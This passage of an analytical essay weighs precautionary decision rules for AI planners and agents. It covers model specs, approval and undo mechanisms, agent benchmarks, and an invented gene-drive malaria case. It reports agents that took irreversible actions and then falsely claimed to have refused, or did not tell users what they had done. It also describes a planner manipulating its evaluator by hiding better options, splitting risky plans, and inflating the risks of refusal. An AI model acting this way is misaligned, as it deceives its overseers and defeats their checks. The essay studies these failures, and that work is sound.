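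The document also contains seven hard constraints that no benefit can outweigh. They forbid, for example, giving serious help to people who want to make weapons capable of mass casualties or attack critical infrastructure such as power grids. Because all seven forbid actions, a model can always obey them all at once by declining. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a bright line will sometimes give the wrong answer, but they think the reliability is worth it. Like Ulysses at the mast, the model is bound in advance, so a persuasive argument for crossing a line is no reason to cross it. The constraints cover only a short list of named harms, and an action isn't on the list just because it is permanent.

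In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) treats the matter largely as preventing mistakes. A model may misread what the user wants or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website, so it should ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It may also understand the task but carry it out badly, and OpenAI lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

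Rules like these avoid the strange behaviour that the formulas produced, because a language model can take into account that sushi is meant to be eaten. But nobody can prove much about a model that relies on judgement, so testing is the only way to find out whether it follows the rules.

### Agents that act first and explain afterwards

Some developers add a check before the agent acts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an assistant whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The assistant can scroll a page without approval because scrolling is never irreversible, but the user has to approve file uploads, which always are. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a more general set of reversibility classes for agents' actions.

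Asking the user for approval is a simple form of deferring to a mentor, and it works well when the user can see what is at stake. Most people can judge whether to upload a file. But they may stop reading the requests if there are too many, and being asked to approve a thirty-year economic plan would not help them understand it.

Other systems plan how to undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system that plans a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if something fails. If an agent has booked a flight and then can't find a hotel, it cancels the flight. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps beforehand, so that people deciding whether to approve an action can check a specific list of steps instead of answering the vague question of whether the action is reversible. These steps still may not restore the original state, because the airline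 might keep a fee.

The usual tests of AI agents rarely reward keeping actions reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that none of the benchmarks it reviews scores whether an agent kept a way to undo its action. An agent that completes its task by making a payment or deleting a file gets full marks, even if the information it relied on later proves out of date.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents hold back when they should. It uses paired tasks, so both needless refusal and recklessness can count against an agent. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Anyone who read only the final message would have counted these runs as cautious.

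*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which a second item could also match the user's request. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one set-up, and three went ahead 29 to 38 points more often in another. A minority of agents therefore already hold back, without a formal penalty, when they can't undo an action.

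The agents were worse at telling users what they had done. In one set-up with a reversible action, 12 agents went ahead at least some of the time, and 11 of them told the user in no more than half of those runs. This is a serious weakness, because reversibility protects people only if they find out in time to reverse the action. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63 per cent of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

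## What does each version decide about the same AI plan?

The differences between the versions of the principle are easier to see when we apply them all to one case. The case here and its numbers are invented.

An AI planner proposes to end malaria with a genetic change that spreads by itself through wild mosquitoes and stops them from carrying the disease. Plan A releases the altered mosquitoes now. Plan B tests them in sealed enclosures while health services expand existing measures such as nets, drugs and vaccines. Under Option R, the evaluator refuses both plans and present trends continue.

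In all three cases, the catastrophe is a self-spreading genetic change that gets out of control and permanently destroys ecosystems people depend on. Refusal carries this risk too, because somebody else may release a cruder version in desperation if malaria gets worse. Plan B makes that less likely by offering hope of a safer version, though some mosquitoes might escape from the enclosures.

| | Plan A: release now | Plan B: contained trials | Option R: refusal |
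|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of irreversible catastrophe | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary benefits | 100 | 60 | 0 |

### Nine rules and three options

An evaluator that tolerates no risk of catastrophe must reject all three options, which is Sunstein's paradox.

If the rule instead applies to proposals but not to refusals, plans A and B both fail it and the evaluator refuses. Refusing gives up 60 units of benefit and raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, although the rule's only purpose was to avoid catastrophe.

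A veto on permanent effects rejects plan A even if its risk of catastrophe is zero, because nobody could recall the mosquitoes after the plan fully succeeded. Plan B passes if the evaluator considers only its intended effects, since people can stop a trial and destroy the mosquitoes. If the evaluator also counts a small chance of escape, plan B fails too, and the result is again refusal.

Maximin gives no answer, because all three options have the same worst case. But if plan A were described as ending malaria before things went wrong, its worst case would be slightly better than the other two, and the evaluator would have to choose it even though it is the most dangerous option. Gardiner's restricted version avoids this problem if the probabilities are reliable, because it then doesn't apply.

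Lexical priority favours plan B because it has the lowest risk of catastrophe. Its benefits play no part in the decision. If the planner found another plan with a risk of 0.19 per cent and benefits of 1, the evaluator would have to prefer it to plan B, giving up 59 units of benefit to reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000.

A risk ceiling of 0.5 per cent rules out plan A. Plan B and refusal both pass, and the evaluator chooses plan B because its benefits are greater. It would still choose plan B if the planner offered the slightly safer but nearly useless alternative. But if plan A's risk were 0.49 per cent, the evaluator would choose plan A, because risks below the ceiling don't affect the choice.

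To compare expected values, the evaluator has to express the harm of a catastrophe in the same units as the benefits. If that harm is *C*, plan A is worth 100 − 0.01*C*, plan B is worth 60 − 0.002*C* and refusal is worth −0.003*C*. Plan A beats plan B when 0.008*C* is less than 40, which means *C* is below 5,000.

| Price of a catastrophe | Plan A | Plan B | Option R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 58 | −3 |
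| 5,000 | 50 | 50 | −15 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 40 | −30 |
| 20,000 | −100 | 20 | −60 |

Refusal never beats plan B, whatever the price, and it beats plan A only when the price is above about 14,300.

A threshold of 5,000 units is hard to interpret without defining a unit. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in Think Global Health. If plan A's 100 units stand for preventing that many deaths every year for twenty years, one unit is about 122,000 lives and the threshold is about 610 million lives. An evaluator would choose plan A if they expected a catastrophe to kill 100 million people, and plan B if they expected it to kill a billion. Both calculations ignore any value that ecosystems have apart from keeping people alive.

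Under the Rio version, the evaluator can still choose any of the three options, but it may not skip cost-effective safeguards just because nobody has proved the mosquitoes would do damage. It also may not ignore the danger of a crude release by somebody else because that danger is unproven, since such a release also threatens irreversible environmental damage.

A burden-of-proof rule blocks plan A until the planner meets a set standard, such as good evidence that the risk is below 0.5 per cent. This resembles the ceiling, except that plan A stays on hold when evidence is missing, whereas under a ceiling the evaluator acts on its best estimate, however weak. Plan B might supply the missing evidence, if the evaluator sets a lower standard for sealed trials than for a release.

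### A hundred approvals

Small risks like plan B's add up, because an evaluator could approve many such plans. If it approves 100 plans, each with an independent 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, even though each plan is well below the 0.5 per cent ceiling. To keep the combined risk to 1 per cent, the evaluator would need a ceiling of about 0.01 per cent per plan. Plan B's risk is twenty times that, so an evaluator that applied this ceiling to plans but not to refusals would refuse plan B and accept the higher risk of option R.

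The risks from refusals can add up in the same way. If an evaluator refuses 100 plans and each refusal leaves a separate 0.3 per cent risk in place, the combined risk is about 26 per cent, and approving all the plans would have been safer.

But the dangers may not be separate. Suppose all 100 plans address the same 0.3 per cent risk, and any one of them would remove that risk but add a new one of 0.2 per cent. Refusing them all leaves a risk of 0.3 per cent, approving one leaves 0.2 per cent, and approving them all leaves 18 per cent. An evaluator that compared each plan with the world as it was at the start would approve all 100, because 0.2 is less than 0.3 every time. The first approved plan removes the original danger, so the evaluator has to update its baseline before it judges the next one.

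Stefánsson notes that keeping the combined risk within a limit requires recalling past decisions as well as foreseeing future ones. Recalling past decisions should be easy for software, provided that every copy of the evaluator shares the same record.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Under lexical priority, plan B is preferred because its estimated risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percentage points lower than that of refusal. If its true risk is 0.35 per cent, the evaluator should have refused. Expected value leaves more room for error, because it also counts plan B's ordinary benefits. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20,000, plan B beats refusal until its risk passes 0.6 per cent. If it counts as a loss of a million, the limit falls to 0.306 per cent, almost the same as under lexical priority.

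An evaluator may be more confident about which of two risks is larger than about the size of either. Stefánsson gives the example of solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Someone might judge that it would reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe by more than it would raise the chance of some unforeseen harm, without being able to put a number on either change.

Whether such a judgement is safe depends on which estimate is wrong. Suppose refusal's 0.3 per cent risk comes entirely from the chance of a crude release by somebody else. Plan B halves that to 0.15 per cent and adds 0.05 per cent for escapes. If a crude release is twice as likely as the evaluator thought, the risk is 0.6 per cent for refusal and 0.35 per cent for plan B, so plan B is still safer. If instead escapes are four times as likely, plan B's risk is also 0.35 per cent, but refusal's stays at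 0.3 per cent, so refusal becomes safer. An evaluator using lexical priority should therefore check the enclosures especially carefully.

The evaluator's mistakes also do more harm when the planner can keep submitting new drafts. Suppose the evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing any plan as dangerous as plan A, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one such plan has passed is just over half after 14 drafts and about 95 per cent after 60.

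### A planner that chooses the menu

So far the evaluator has seen all three options, but a planner that chooses which plans to submit can change the verdict without saying anything false.

Suppose the planner favours plan A and the evaluator counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000. If the evaluator sees every option, it chooses plan B, which is worth 40. If the planner leaves out plan B, the evaluator approves plan A, because plan A is worth 0 and refusal is worth −30. Leaving out plan B has the same effect if the evaluator counts a catastrophe as any loss between 5,000 and about 14,300. An evaluator can therefore correctly count the harm from refusing and still approve a bad plan because the planner didn't show it a better one.

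If the planner leaves out plan B, plan A is refused under both lexical priority and the ceiling, which would suit a planner that wanted nothing done. But the planner can get a plan past the ceiling by splitting it. If it submits a plan with a 1 per cent risk as ten separate steps of about 0.1 per cent each, every step passes.

The planner can also exaggerate the dangers of refusal. With plan B missing, an evaluator using lexical priority would approve plan A if the planner convinced it that refusal carried a risk above 1 per cent. This tactic fails against an evaluator that ignores the risks of refusing, which is a point in favour of exempting refusals from the rule. But such an evaluator will sometimes choose the more dangerous option, as it did here.

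In Drexler's open agency model, the evaluator sees many competing plans, which makes it harder for any one model to hide a good one. This helps less if all the plans come from copies of the same model, since they may all leave out the same thing.

### The argument over real gene drives

The planner's genetic change resembles a real technology called a *gene drive*. A mosquito normally passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that gets passed to more than half, so it can spread through a whole population. In an ideal case, where carriers pass it to all their offspring and it doesn't affect their survival, a gene drive that starts in 1 per cent of the population's gene copies reaches about 72 per cent after seven generations and over 99 per cent after nine. Researchers hope to use gene drives either to make mosquito populations collapse or to stop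 mosquitoes from transmitting malaria.

As of August 2026, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, according to a Think Global Health review. In cages and large indoor enclosures, even small releases had devastated mosquito populations. Target Malaria, a research consortium, hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030.

In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted something close to a burden-of-proof rule. Their decision calls on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even experimentally, only after a sound risk assessment of each case and with measures in place to limit any harm (InforMEA, the UN treaty portal). The peasants' movement La Via Campesina thought this too weak. Its representative Guy Kastler said that the UN "should have decided a clear moratorium on gene drives" (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). Governments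 adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms in Yerevan in October 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, almost passed a moratorium at its congress in Abu Dhabi. The motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), describes such engineering as irreversible. It called on members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce in nature until the congress voted otherwise, but would have let contained research continue. The motion would therefore have ruled out plan A and allowed plan B. Good results from plan B would not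 have been enough to allow plan A, because only a vote could lift the moratorium.

More than 90 organisations supported a moratorium, according to GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic engineering. The sponsors argued, in an explanation published by IUCN (2025), that nobody can predict effects across whole ecosystems by studying changes in a single organism. If they are right, plan B could never produce the evidence that plan A needs, and a burden-of-proof rule would block plan A for as long as a ban would.

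The moratorium motion lost by one vote, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). Members instead adopted a policy of judging each case separately, with 88 per cent in favour according to Revive & Restore, a supporter of the policy. In the policy, IUCN (2025) calls for a staged approach and tells assessors to consider cumulative effects, alternatives that don't use synthetic biology, and "the implications of inaction". The moratorium motion doesn't mention any harm from holding back. IUCN also asks people to assess risks and benefits independently before weighing them, which should keep hopes for a project from biasing estimates of its dangers.

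However, the policy calls on decision-makers to consider the principle of *in dubio pro natura*, which means favouring nature when in doubt. This principle is less helpful for malaria, where a release mainly endangers ecosystems and refusing one mainly harms people.

Staged release can also fail for political reasons. In August 2025 Target Malaria released a small number of genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. They were modified to produce mostly male offspring but carried no gene drive. The project had biosafety, environmental and local community approvals, but the national authorities then ordered it to suspend its work. An evaluator estimating the benefits of a plan like B should allow for the chance that somebody stops it between stages. The risk may also be divided unevenly among the stages. A gene drive can spread from a small release, so the first outdoor trial may carry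 much of the risk of plan A.

Think Global Health complains that some campaigners describe the risks of gene drives much more vividly than the risks of doing nothing, which was Sunstein's complaint about precaution in general. But it doesn't support plan A. It wants field trials first, and asks what would happen if the mosquitoes crossed into countries that had never agreed to them, or if a drive aimed at one species left others spreading malaria. Rosen (2026) is less patient, arguing in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people only have to be brave enough to use it.

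Think Global Health also proposes limiting the developers' control over the decision. They would supply the mosquitoes and the safety data, but they would not be both the technology's main sponsors and advocates and the judges of whether it was ready. Health ministries and biosafety authorities would define the question, and independent African-led groups would run the trials. In the equivalent arrangement for an AI planner, someone else would decide what problem the plans should solve and look for alternatives the planner left out.

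### What people would have to judge

Each rule leaves some of the work to people, and the amount varies a great deal.

| Rule | What people have to judge | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance for all options | Whether each option carries any risk | An option with no risk |
| Zero tolerance for proposals | Whether each plan carries any risk | A plan with no risk |
| Veto on permanent effects | Whether anyone could undo each plan's effects | A way to recall the mosquitoes |
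| Maximin | Which worst case is least bad | Any difference between the worst cases |
| Lexical priority | What counts as a catastrophe and which option is least likely to cause one | Plan B's risk rising above 0.3% |
| Ceiling of 0.5% | What risk is acceptable and how large each risk is | Plan A's risk falling to 0.5% |
| Expected value | Every probability and benefit, and the price of a catastrophe | The price passing 5,000 |
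| Rio | Whether a threat is serious or irreversible and which safeguards are cost-effective | Nothing, since Rio selects no option |
| Burden of proof | What standard to set and whether the evidence meets it | Evidence that plan A meets the standard |

People can set the ceiling, the weight given to a catastrophe and the standard of proof without understanding the plan, by debating them in public before the planner submits anything. Estimating the probabilities is harder because it requires forecasting what a superhuman plan would do. Zero tolerance takes the least skill to apply, since almost every plan carries some risk and would be vetoed, but it gives the worst results in this case.

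Lexical priority only requires people to compare the options, including refusal. They have some experience of forecasting a world where present trends continue, but much less of forecasting one that an AI has redesigned. The comparison can therefore be wrong even if they judge refusal well.

If the planner bears the burden of proof, it does much of the work, but people still have to check what it submits. If it can persuade them that weak evidence is strong, it can meet any standard they set. Plan B helps because people can run the trials themselves and count the surviving mosquitoes without following the planner's reasoning. But they could not learn from the count what the mosquitoes would do outside the enclosures.
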